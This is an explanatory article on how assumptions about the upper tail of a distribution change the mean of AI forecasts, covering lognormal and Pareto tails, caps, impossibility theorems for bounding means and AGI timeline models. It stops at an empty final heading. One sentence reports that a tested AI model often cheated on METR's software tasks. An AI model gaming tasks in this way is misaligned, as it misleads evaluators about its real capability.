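# How Untestable Tail Assumptions Change the Mean Output of AI Forecasting Models

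## Mean, median and the upper tail of an AI forecast

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) cover questions such as the year in which machines will equal human experts, or the losses from a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Forecasters usually express them as probability distributions, which assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and then highlight one number, nearly always the median or the mean. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median. The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The two are equal in a symmetric distribution. Many AI forecasts, however, are heavily skewed, with a long upper tail of unlikely but very large outcomes, and their mean can be many times the median. The mean can also depend on assumptions about extreme outcomes that forecasters cannot test with the available evidence.

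Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% interval of $1bn to $1,000bn for the losses from some AI-related event. This usually means that she puts a 5% chance on a loss below $1bn and a 5% chance on a loss above $1,000bn. The endpoints are then the 5th and 95th percentiles of her forecast. These two percentiles do not determine the mean, so an analyst has to assume a shape for the rest of the distribution. For a positive quantity that ranges over several powers of ten, the usual choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal bell curve.

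In billions of dollars, the natural logarithms of the endpoints are 0 and 6.908. The centre of the bell curve, μ, is halfway between them at 3.454, so the median loss is e^3.454, or about $32bn. The 95th percentile of a normal curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the standard deviation σ is 3.454 / 1.645 = 2.100. The mean of a lognormal is e^(μ + σ²/2), which here is e^5.658, or about $287bn, nine times the median. About 85% of the probability lies below the mean.

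Most of that $287bn comes from the top 5% of the distribution, the upper tail. Losses up to $1,000bn contribute $287bn × Φ(1.645 − 2.100) = $287bn × 0.325 = $93bn, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations. Larger losses contribute the other $194bn, about two-thirds of the mean, but the forecaster gave only their total probability.

Intervals this wide occur in practice. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, tried to measure the length of software task, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, a factor of nearly 900 between the ends. METR does not regard the figure as robust. The upper end is 160 times the estimate and the lower end is about a fifth of it, so the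 interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale and a lognormal would fit it badly.

### Changing only the tail

An analyst who thinks the lognormal allows absurdly large losses can truncate it by discarding outcomes beyond a bound and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. For a bound B, the truncated mean is 287 × Φ(b − σ) / Φ(b), where b = (ln B − μ) / σ. The mean is 287 × 0.3246 / 0.95 = 98 with a bound of $1,000bn, 287 × 0.7394 / 0.9969 = 213 with a bound of $10,000bn, and 287 × 0.9589 / 0.9999 = 275 with a bound of $100,000bn.

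Another analyst might trust the lognormal only up to the 95th percentile, $1,000bn. She then has to pick a tail family, the mathematical form of the upper tail. A common alternative is the Pareto family, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls as a power of that value. Above $1,000bn, the exceedance probability (the chance that the loss is above x) becomes 5% × (1,000 / x)^α, where the tail exponent α sets how fast the tail thins. The average loss within this tail is 1,000 × α / (α − 1). The overall mean is therefore 93 + 0.05 × 1,000 × α / (α − 1), where 93 is the contribution from losses below $1,000bn. The mean is 93 + 100 = 193 for an exponent of 2, 93 + 150 = 243 for 1.5, and 93 + 550 = 643 for 1.1. If the exponent is 1 or below, the mean is infinite.

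| Assumption about the tail | Median ($bn) | Mean ($bn) | Chance of a loss above $10,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, no bound | 31.6 | 287 | 0.31% |
| Lognormal truncated at $1,000bn | 27.7 | 98 | 0 |
| Lognormal truncated at $10,000bn | 31.4 | 213 | 0 |
| Lognormal truncated at $100,000bn | 31.6 | 275 | 0.30% |
| Pareto above the 95th percentile, exponent 2 | 31.6 | 193 | 0.05% |
| Pareto above the 95th percentile, exponent 1.5 | 31.6 | 243 | 0.16% |
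| Pareto above the 95th percentile, exponent 1.1 | 31.6 | 643 | 0.40% |
| Pareto above the 95th percentile, exponent 1 or below | 31.6 | infinite | 0.5% or more |

The median stays between 28 and 32 throughout, and it moves only because truncation shifts the discarded probability onto smaller losses. To choose between a mean of $243bn and one of $643bn, the forecaster would have to know whether the chance of a loss above $10,000bn, shown in the last column, is 0.16% or 0.40%. Requiring a density without jumps doesn't settle the choice either, because a Pareto tail that met the lognormal continuously at $1,000bn would need an exponent of 0.98, and its mean would be infinite.

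A cap counts every outcome beyond a bound as equal to the bound, whereas truncation removes those outcomes. With a cap at $1,000bn, the top 5% still contributes 0.05 × 1,000 = $50bn, so the mean is $143bn, compared with $98bn under truncation at the same bound. The capped mean rises to $243bn with a cap at $10,000bn and $281bn with a cap at $100,000bn. An analyst who uses a cap accepts that losses above the bound can happen and limits only how much each one counts, while one who truncates is claiming that they cannot happen. A cap above the median leaves the median unchanged because it removes no probability.

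The mean of a capped quantity is called the restricted mean, and medical statisticians use it routinely. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the mean of the smaller of two numbers, the time to an event and a chosen horizon t*, and insist that researchers state t* explicitly. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* explains that the measure is used because trials end before every patient has had the event, so the full mean cannot be estimated. Terminology varies, and *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* uses "truncated" for a survival time that is capped in the sense used above.

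No real loss is infinite, and capping losses makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on the cap. With a tail exponent of 1, the mean is $373bn if the cap is $100,000bn, roughly a year of world output, and $488bn if the cap is $1,000,000bn. Every further factor of ten adds another $115bn. One analyst may cap losses at a year's output and another at the value of all the world's assets, and the forecaster's interval gives no basis for choosing between them.

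### Bounds and families that nobody elicited

Most AI forecasting models combine several uncertain inputs instead of fitting a single curve. Analysts do this by Monte Carlo simulation. They run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from assumed distributions, then calculate the mean and quantiles of the results. This avoids some impossible algebra but adds no information about the tails, because the results depend on the distribution families and bounds the analysts assumed. Random sampling also adds noise, mostly to the mean. With 1,000 draws from the lognormal above, the standard error is about $82bn for the mean and less than $3bn for the median.

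The input distributions are often judgements. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the automation of AI research. The project warns that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows unusually clearly what experts supply and what analysts add. Its nine models of cyberattack each multiply the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. For a model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, the researchers questioned nine cybersecurity experts. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that each expert gave four numbers per input: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that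 the truth lay between them.

The experts were never asked for an absolute maximum, and those answers don't contain one unless an expert claims complete confidence. The analysts introduced one through their choice of distribution family. For quantities such as damage, they used the PERT distribution, a single-peaked curve with a hard lower bound a, a hard upper bound b and a most likely value m. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6. A fitting procedure then searched for the a and b that best matched the experts' ranges. If a and m stay fixed, each extra dollar on b adds about 17 cents to the mean.

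Murray and colleagues sensibly used bounded curves to exclude impossible values. Even with these bounds, the mean total risk from the human experts' answers lay above the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the results. The same is true of the lognormal example, whose middle half runs from about $8bn to $130bn, well below the mean. Murray and colleagues also list the tail among their limitations. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, in which rare catastrophes contribute much of the expected harm, and they think modelling it separately would be better than relying on experts to allow for it implicitly.

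The choice of distribution can be a single software setting. Guesstimate, a tool for building such models, lets the user enter a range and choose a normal, uniform or lognormal distribution (*Input Types*). For a range of 1 to 1,000, the lognormal again has a mean of 287, while the normal and the uniform both have a mean and median of about 500. The normal also puts nearly 5% of its probability on negative losses. The median is insensitive to the tail, but a bad choice for the body of the curve can still distort it.

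Some methods require the analyst to set a maximum for each input. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) works through a data-poisoning case in which every input has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. A thousand simulations give an expected annual loss of $55,884, with a 10th percentile of $30,743 and a 90th percentile of $87,879. The mean falls well within this range, as expected when the chosen maxima exclude extreme values. The paper still finds the raw distribution unstable near its limits, so it truncates the distribution at a low and a high percentile that the analyst selects.

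The same problem arises outside AI. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) surveys how clinical trials draw on expert judgement. All but 8 of the 41 publications it covers ended in a parametric distribution (a curve from a named family). It also reports that experts find it more intuitive to give most likely values than values in the tails, even though the tail matters most to the mean of a skewed distribution.

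### What makes a tail assumption unverifiable

A tail assumption is unverifiable when at least two tails fit all the available evidence equally well but give different means. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, shows how easily this happens. He imagines an expert who reports a median and two quartiles. A normal distribution, a Student's t with five degrees of freedom, and a Cauchy can all match her answers exactly, yet their tails differ widely. Even when she also gives a 10th and a 90th percentile, practically any symmetric, single-peaked curve still fits once he allows for realistic imprecision, with each stated percentile off by up to 2.5 percentage points and each value by up to 0.05. Gosling recommends testing how far results depend on the tail and showing experts what the fitted curve implies, though he concedes that feedback cannot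 make their judgements exact.

The problem in his example gets worse if the expert's quantity is the logarithm of a loss. The normal curve then gives a lognormal loss distribution, which has a finite mean. The t and the Cauchy give loss distributions with infinite means, because their tails thin too slowly to offset the exponential growth of the loss.

The same thing can happen to the $1bn to $1,000bn forecast even if its percentiles are exact. The log-logistic, a family common in survival analysis, can match the lognormal's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Its upper quartile would be $115bn, compared with $130bn for the lognormal, a difference few forecasters could claim to perceive. A log-logistic has a finite mean only when its shape parameter exceeds 1, and here the parameter is ln 19 / 3.454 = 0.85, so the mean is infinite.

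Even when a tail assumption cannot be tested, an economic or physical argument can make one tail more credible than another, and further questions can narrow the range of plausible tails. But the mean then depends on that argument. Without some assumption about the tail, no finite sample can put an upper bound on the mean.

### Dates, quantities and probabilities

How far the tail can move the mean depends on what the model forecasts. Dates have no latest possible value, and the event may never happen. One of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model puts his 10th percentile for the full automation of coding at 2027.5, his median at 2032.5 and his 90th percentile at 2085. The last tenth of his probability could lie anywhere after 2085. If the outcomes in that tenth average 2200 instead of 2100, the mean moves ten years later, but the three published percentiles stay the same. If a forecast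 gives any probability to the event never happening, it has no finite mean, but it still has a median date as long as that probability is less than half.

A published mean date may therefore depend on an unstated choice about how to count late runs. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from the researcher Tom Davidson's model of AI's economic effects, has a median of 2043.2 for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any cognitive task a person can) and a mean of 2051.4. It gives the 90th percentile only as 2100 or later. A rough estimate of the mean from the published quantiles is about 2052 if every run in that late group is counted as 2100, and about 2047 if those runs are dropped. The published mean thus looks like a restricted mean with a cap at 2100, though this can't be confirmed from the quantiles alone.

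Quantities such as economic growth, computing power and financial losses have no upper limit except physical ones, and models tend to calculate them in ways that lengthen the upper tail. When an analyst multiplies uncertain factors, their logarithms add, and the distribution of the product tends towards a lognormal. Compounding similarly turns symmetric uncertainty about the annual growth rate into skewed uncertainty about the size of the economy decades later, and the skew increases with the horizon. These are the outputs to which the whole table above applies.

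Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the upper tail of a probability forecast has a limited effect on its mean. If a forecaster is unsure of the probability of a catastrophe, changing the top 5% of her distribution can shift the mean by at most five percentage points. For small risks, that can still be a large relative change, since a shift from 0.5% to 5% is a tenfold increase. Murray and colleagues found that their experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and suggest that the bound at 1 may be part of the reason. If an analyst multiplies the probability by an unbounded loss, the bound no longer limits the mean, because the expected loss also depends on the tail of the loss.

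## What data can and cannot establish about a mean

No finite sample, however large, can put an upper bound on a mean without some assumption about the tail, and a few lines of arithmetic show why.

Suppose a quantity has a mean of 10 and the forecaster has 1,000 independent observations of it. Suppose we then scale all the existing probabilities down by a fraction e and put the freed probability on a single value, M/e. The new mean is (1 − e) × 10 + e × (M/e), or roughly 10 + M. If e is one in a million and M is 100, the added value is 100 million and the mean rises from 10 to about 110. But the chance that 1,000 observations all miss the added value is 0.999999^1000, or 99.9%, so the data would almost certainly not reveal which distribution produced them. If M were a million, the added value would be larger, but the chance of missing it would still be 99.9%. The median moves only to the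 50.00005th percentile of the original distribution.

### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no useful confidence interval for the mean is valid for every distribution on the real line with a finite mean. If a procedure turns a sample into an interval that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every such distribution, the interval must also contain any other given number at least 95% of the time.

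*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof. For any number y above the true mean, one can contaminate the true distribution, as above, so that its mean becomes exactly y, with an e so small that the change would almost never show up in n observations. The procedure's interval must contain y 95% of the time when the data come from the contaminated distribution. Data from the true distribution look the same except with probability at most n × e, so the interval must also contain y at least 95% − n × e of the time under the true distribution. Because e can be arbitrarily small, that probability must be at least 95%. The same argument works for every y below the mean, so the interval has infinite expected length.

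A matching result holds for hypothesis tests. If a test of whether the mean is zero raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any other mean. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) treats the two results as separate kinds of impossibility and traces both through later work in economics.

Larger samples don't help, because the theorem holds for every sample size n. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that sampling until the data look conclusive doesn't help either. She also covers a corollary that an analyst cannot use the data to compute a reliable upper limit on the expected error of any estimate of the mean. Romano and Wolf (2000) add in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that the result holds even if every distribution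 under consideration has a finite variance and finite higher moments (averages of higher powers).

The textbook confidence interval for a mean is the sample average plus or minus about two standard errors. For any one distribution with a finite variance, its coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, but the sample size needed to get close to 95% depends on the distribution, which the analyst doesn't know. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, has the same weakness. Romano and Wolf give the example of a quantity that is nearly always 0 and very occasionally 1. If the chance of a 1 is 0.1%, a sample of 100 consists entirely of zeros about 90% of the time. Every resample is then all zeros too, so the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero and misses the true mean.

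All of this assumes the favourable case of independent draws from one unchanging distribution, but someone forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive has no such draws.

### A lower bound without an upper bound

The theorem rules out both upper and lower bounds on the mean because it allows values of either sign. Losses, compute and durations cannot be negative, so rare values cannot lower their means much, and data can establish a lower bound. An upper bound is still ruled out because rare values can raise the mean without limit.

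Markov's inequality gives the simplest lower bound, and *Lower confidence bounds for the mean via Markov's Inequality* starts from it. A non-negative quantity with mean μ has at most a 5% chance of being 20μ or more, because a higher chance would by itself push the mean above μ. A single observation x therefore gives 95% confidence that the mean is at least x/20. For example, an observation of 10 gives a lower bound of 0.5.

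*An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) justifies better lower bounds on the mean by proving a 2005 conjecture about a test that uses random weights. The analyst splits a total weight of one at random into n + 1 pieces, then assigns one piece to each of the n observations and the leftover piece to zero, the lowest possible value. She repeats the split many times and takes the 5th percentile of the weighted averages as a 95% lower bound on the mean. Three observations of 10 give a bound of 3.7, and a hundred observations of 10 give 9.7.

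*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) studies a test of whether the mean is at most 1. In this test, a gambler bets a fixed fraction of their wealth on each observation, and every unit staked returns x units, where x is the observed value. If the mean is at most 1, the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average. The p-value is one divided by the final wealth under the best fraction chosen in hindsight, and the paper proves that it is valid for any sample size. The test gives the same 3.7 and 9.7 in the examples above, and with one observation it reduces to Markov's bound.

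An upper bound assigns the leftover weight to the highest possible value instead of zero. If there is no highest value, the bound is infinite. So data alone can show that the mean loss exceeds some budget, but never that it stays within one.

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same asymmetry in other quantities, such as the number of peaks in a distribution. An analyst can be 95% confident that a distribution has at least three peaks, but generally not that it has at most three, because it could have another peak too small to show up in the data. His method takes the smallest value of the quantity among all distributions close enough to the data to be plausible. When the quantity is the mean of a non-negative variable, the smallest value is informative but the largest is infinite. Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation*,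 builds lower bounds on means in much this way and applies them to a data set for which critics had questioned the standard methods.

### Why the median is easier to estimate

A two-sided interval for the median needs no assumption about the tail. Each independent draw from a continuous distribution falls below the median with probability one half, so among 100 draws, the number below the median is between 40 and 60 with probability 96.5%. The interval from the 40th smallest observation to the 61st smallest therefore contains the median 96.5% of the time, for any continuous distribution. Raising the largest observation from a thousand to a trillion would not change the interval. *Nonparametric Theory: Scale and Location Parameters* shows that confidence bounds for any percentile can be built from ranked observations in this way.

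The statistician Frank Hampel's influence function is a standard measure of how much a statistic depends on extreme values. It is the change in the statistic when a small fraction e of the probability is moved to a value x, divided by e, as e shrinks towards zero. For the mean it is x minus the mean, which grows without bound as x gets more extreme. For the median it is 1/(2f) when x is above the median and −1/(2f) when x is below, however far away x is, where f is the height of the probability density at the median. In the lognormal loss example, moving 0.1% of the probability to a loss of $1,000,000bn adds about $1,000bn to the mean and $0.08bn to the median.

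The breakdown point of a statistic is the smallest share of a sample that an adversary must corrupt to move the statistic arbitrarily far. A single corrupted observation can move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is one half, the highest possible for a statistic that shifts by a given amount when every observation shifts by that amount.

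These measures don't show that the median is a better choice than the mean. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, points out that the classic work on robustness assumes contaminated data, in which a few observations don't belong to the population of interest. It makes sense to use a statistic that ignores errors such as a misplaced decimal point. But if the extreme values are genuine, as a catastrophic loss from AI would be, the population mean includes them, and a statistic that ignores them measures something else.

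Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the median's advantage largely disappears when the analyst wants a median that depends on a continuous variable, such as the median loss at each exact level of model capability. Without further assumptions, an interval for that conditional median must contain a single new outcome as often as it contains the median, so it cannot shrink to the median however much data she collects.

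### Simulation can miss the mean too

Even a modeller who chooses every distribution herself can't draw enough samples to avoid these problems if the tail is heavy enough. For example, a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 1.1 has a true mean of 1.1 / 0.1 = 11, but the average of 10,000 simulated draws is typically only 6 or 7.

The chance that a draw exceeds a value T is T^(−1.1), so on average only one of 10,000 draws exceeds 10,000^(1/1.1), or about 4,300. Values above T contribute 11 × T^(−0.1) to the mean, which for this T is about 4.8, nearly half of the true mean of 11. A typical run samples such values once or not at all, so the remaining 6.2 is a rough estimate of its average. A closer approximation, using the limiting distribution for sums of such variables, puts the most common average near 6.4 and the median across runs near 7.

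| Draws | Value exceeded about once per run | Rough typical average (true mean 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 4,300 | 6.2 |
| 1 million | 285,000 | 7.9 |
| 1 billion | 150 million | 9.3 |
| 100 billion | 10 billion | 9.9 |

The average over all possible runs is still 11, because a few runs come out far too high. In about 3% of runs with 10,000 draws, at least one draw exceeds 100,000, which adds more than 10 to that run's average. A modeller who saw such a run would probably suspect a bug. The distribution's median is 1.88, and an estimate of it from 10,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.02.

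### Where the median misleads

The median becomes unstable when a distribution has two separate clusters. Suppose a forecaster thinks some event will happen either between 2028 and 2032 or between 2068 and 2072, with the dates spread evenly within each period. Lowering the early period's probability from 51% to 49% moves her median from late 2031 to early 2068. Her mean moves by less than a year, from 2049.6 to 2050.4, though it falls between the two periods, when she is sure the event won't happen. The influence function indicates that the median can jump, because the density f is zero between the clusters and 1/(2f) is therefore infinite.

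Bounds can also move the median if they affect enough of the probability. Truncating a distribution at its median makes the old lower quartile the new median, which in the loss example would cut the median from $32bn to about $8bn. A cap below the median becomes the new median. For example, if a forecast gives more than half its probability to dates after 2100 and is capped at 2100, its median is 2100 and it provides little other information.

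The sum of several medians also may not equal the median of the total. Imagine ten independent AI-related risks, each with a 10% chance of a $100bn loss and otherwise no loss. The median loss from each is zero, so the medians sum to zero. But the chance that none of the ten happens is 0.9^10, or 35%, and the median total loss is $100bn. The mean loss from each is $10bn, and the means sum to the correct mean total of $100bn, as they would even if the risks were linked. An insurer or government that budgets for each risk at its median can end up with nothing set aside for losses that will probably occur.

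A forecaster who works with the logarithm of a quantity and then converts back gets the same median but a different mean. For example, the median of 1, 10 and 1,000 is 10, and the median of their base-10 logarithms (0, 1 and 3) is 1, which converts back to 10. The mean of the original numbers is 337, but the mean of their logarithms is 1.33, which converts back to about 21.5. Two analysts with identical beliefs can therefore report very different averages if one of them averages on a logarithmic scale.

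### Single numbers and bounded quantities

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that nobody should forecast such variables with a single number. They wrote during the Covid-19 pandemic, in reply to critics who said that forecasts of deaths had failed. They thought both the forecasters and their critics were wrong, because even an accurate point forecast of a fat-tailed variable gives almost no information about the risk.

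Much of their argument is about how slowly sample averages converge. If the tail exponent is 1 or below, there is no finite mean to converge to. Between 1 and 2, the average converges so slowly that the necessary data may never exist. They calculate that with an exponent of about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, and Cirillo repeats this in his section of *Forecasting* (2020).

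They estimate that the tail exponent for pandemic deaths is below 1, using 72 pandemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, and report similar values for random subsets of 30. They also show that growth can easily produce such tails. If a growth rate follows an exponential distribution, which has a fairly thin tail, the quantity that grows at that rate has a Pareto tail. The exponent is 0.5 in their example.

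They still do not recommend the median, because they regard most of what happens in the middle of the distribution as noise. They want planners to study the extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they set the height of dykes. They accept that the probability of exceeding a threshold is much easier to estimate than a mean, but consider that probability inadequate for managing risk, because a small error in the probability of a huge loss produces a large error in the expected loss.

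Real quantities have limits. A pandemic, for example, cannot kill more people than are alive, and Taleb and colleagues themselves call the risk from pandemics only "apparently infinite". A limit makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the limit, as in the loss example.

With an exponent of 0.5 and a minimum of 1, a cap at B gives a mean of 2√B − 1. The mean is about 2,000 if the cap is a million and about 20,000 if it is a hundred million, while the median is 4 in both cases. An analyst who knows the exact shape of the tail, but knows the cap only to within a factor of 100, therefore knows the mean only to within a factor of 10.

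When the shape is also unknown, a bound still makes confidence intervals possible. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a standard interval, the sample average plus or minus (b − a) × √(ln(2/α) / 2n), where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values, n is the number of observations and 1 − α is the confidence level. With 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3% of the range. That is $43bn if losses cannot exceed $1,000bn, and $4,300bn if the limit is $100,000bn. If the limit is ten times higher, keeping the same margin in dollars takes a hundred times as many observations.

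Better methods narrow the interval, but they cannot remove its dependence on the bound. Suppose that none of 1,000 recorded incidents cost more than $1bn. A loss with a probability of 0.3% per incident would be absent from 5% of samples of this size, so a 95% upper limit on the mean has to allow for a 0.3% chance of the worst possible loss. This adds $3bn to the limit if the worst loss is $1,000bn, and $300bn if it is $100,000bn. A bound is useful when it is not too large relative to the number of observations, so the value of everything in the world is a valid but nearly useless bound on the cost of a cyberattack.

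Other assumptions can take the place of a maximum. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) uses a limit on the variance or a similar moment. The analyst must know this limit in advance; knowing only that the variance is finite is not enough. Müller instead assumes that the extreme tail is roughly Pareto. His test models the eight largest observations separately from the rest and needs at least 50 independent observations. In his simulations, it produces far fewer false positives than existing methods. But it requires a finite variance, and therefore a tail exponent above 2, which excludes the cases that worry Taleb and colleagues most.

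Taleb and colleagues claim that the tail exponent can be estimated rather quickly even when the mean cannot. Müller is more cautious, since a sample of 50 or 100 contains only a handful of observations from the tail. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) proves that a confidence interval for the exponent cannot be as short as possible if it must remain valid across a broad class of nearly Pareto tails, because it has to allow for the worst departure from the Pareto shape.

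Estimating the exponent takes a lot of data even when the tail is perfectly Pareto. The usual standard error is the estimated exponent divided by the square root of the number of tail observations. If the true exponent is 1.1, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 120 tail observations, or 2,400 losses if the tail is the top 5%. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.9 to 1.3, which includes exponents for which the mean is infinite.

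## Models that forecast when advanced AI arrives

A forecaster who thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might never arrive has to choose a date for "never", because her mean arrival date is otherwise undefined. Suppose she gives a 90% chance that AGI arrives, at dates that average 2040, and a 10% chance that it never does. If she counts never as 2100, her mean is 0.9 × 2040 + 0.1 × 2100 = 2046. With the same beliefs about AI, her mean is 2086 if she counts never as 2500 and 2136 if she counts it as 3000.

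The short note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* describes two ways to avoid the problem. One is to use the conditional mean, which averages only the cases in which AGI arrives and is 2040 here. The other is to use the median, which the note takes to be what most people mean, since forecasting sites and surveys that define their figures commonly use it.

The conditional mean does not reflect the forecaster's doubt that advanced AI will ever arrive. If she raises her probability of "never" from 10% to 40% and changes nothing else, the conditional mean stays at 2040, but her median moves later, as it should. If the probability of "never" is p, her median is the 0.5 / (1 − p) quantile of her arrival dates, assuming AI arrives. This is the 56th percentile when p is 10% and the 83rd when p is 40%. The median therefore depends on the probability of "never" but not on the date used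 to represent "never".

### Waiting times with an infinite mean

A forecaster can be certain that AGI will arrive and still forecast an infinite mean waiting time. Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives an example. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance of n years in a row without AGI is the average of (1 − p)^n over those values, which is 1 / (n + 1). After N years without AGI, the chance of at least t more such years is therefore (N + 1) / (N + t + 1), or roughly N / (N + t) when N is large.

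The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived N / (N + t) differently. If the present is a random moment in the whole wait, the fraction u that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the whole wait is N / u. More than t years remain if u is less than N / (N + t), which has probability N / (N + t).

Researchers usually date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so N is 70. The median remaining wait is 70 years, because 70 / (70 + 70) is one half. The mean wait is the area under the curve N / (N + t). Up to a horizon of H years, that area is 70 × ln((70 + H) / 70), which is called the restricted mean. It is 62 years for a horizon of 100 years, 191 for 1,000 and 348 for 10,000. Every further factor of ten adds about 161 years, so the full mean is infinite. This is the same Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, applied to time instead of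 money.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used Laplace's rule as a starting point. After 64 years without AGI up to 2020, the rule gives a 1 − 65/81 = 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this much too high. The rule starts with a 50% chance that the first year of AI research produces AGI and a 91% chance that one of the first ten years does. The 91% also depends on the arbitrary choice of one-year trials. It becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

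He therefore made the starting assumptions adjustable. The user chooses when the trials began and what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year or a 1% increase in research effort or computing power. She also chooses the probability that the first trial succeeds, and a number of "virtual successes" that controls how fast failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the next trial succeeds with probability 1 / (X + n/v).

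For calendar years, Davidson's central choice for X is 300, based on what he calls fairly weak comparisons with other ambitious technologies. With one virtual success, the chance of no AGI for t years after 2020 is 363 / (363 + t), which has the same form as Gott's result but a much larger N. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 4% and the median wait rises to 363 years, but the mean is still infinite.

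The number of virtual successes is also the tail exponent. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, all of which give an infinite mean. A value of 2 would give a finite mean. The table keeps X at 300 and varies only the number of virtual successes.

| Virtual successes | Chance that all of the first 64 years fail | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Median wait after 2020 | Mean wait after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
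| 0.5 | 84% | 3.6% | 640 years | infinite |
| 1 | 82% | 4.2% | 363 years | infinite |
| 2 | 82% | 4.7% | about 275 years | about 660 years |

The 64 years of failure are almost equally likely in all three rows, so the historical record can't be used to choose between them. Davidson relies on intuition instead, and argues that values far from his range have odd consequences. He also points out, correctly, that the choice hardly affects the probability for 2036, the figure he most wanted to estimate. The same isn't true of the mean, or of the median, which more than doubles between the bottom row and the top one. When most of the probability lies centuries away, the median also falls in the distant future.

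Davidson's overall estimate combines several of these rules and starts with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible. He arrives at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low-end inputs give 5% by 2100 and his high-end inputs 35%, so the median falls after 2100 in all three versions. If the wait is capped at 2100 and the probability is spread evenly between the published dates, the restricted mean wait is about 78 years with the low-end inputs, 70 with the central ones and 62 with the high-end ones, out of a maximum of 80. The cap makes the three versions look fairly similar, even though the chance of AGI by 2100 is seven times as high with the high-end inputs as with the low-end ones.

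Davidson deliberately left out any evidence about how close AI systems were to the goal and expected readers to update his figures with it, so the figures are not current forecasts.

### The last year of a simulation

Other models estimate how much computation AGI would need and then when developers could afford it. The best known comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used the human brain as its main reference point. Its median forecast was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project.

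The late dates in such a model come from the highest estimates of the computation required. Davidson quotes an estimate from a draft of Cotra's report that repeating the work of evolution would take 10^41 operations. The largest training run when he wrote, GPT-3's, took about 3 × 10^23. Developers would close this gap of 58 doublings in about 2078 if the effective computation available to them doubled every year from 2020, and in about 2310 if it doubled every five years. The dates in model runs that use such high estimates therefore depend on growth rates many decades from now. Readers cannot use Cotra's median to calculate a mean, or to tell how she counted model runs that were still short of the requirement at the end of her forecast.

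Davidson's later full takeoff model allows a more direct test. It also starts from a computation requirement, but adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. In its published Monte Carlo results, 89% of runs reach full economic automation before 2100, and the other 11% have no date. The median date for full automation is 2043.3 and the mean is 2051.5. If that mean counts the undated runs as 2100, as the AGI dates from the same model suggest, then counting them as 2200 would raise it to 2062.5. Counting them as 2500 would raise the mean to 2095.5, and counting them as 3000 would raise it to 2150.5, while the median would stay at 2043.3.

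The *Full Takeoff Model*, a code repository from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, lets anyone set the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of each input and rerun the simulation. But its instructions don't explain how the program treats a run that would continue past the simulation's final year.

New data have since moved the median far more than any way of handling late runs could. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than the full takeoff model assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that updating the model brings its median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later Epoch model of the same type, gives 2034 when each input is set to its median.

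### The AI Futures Model

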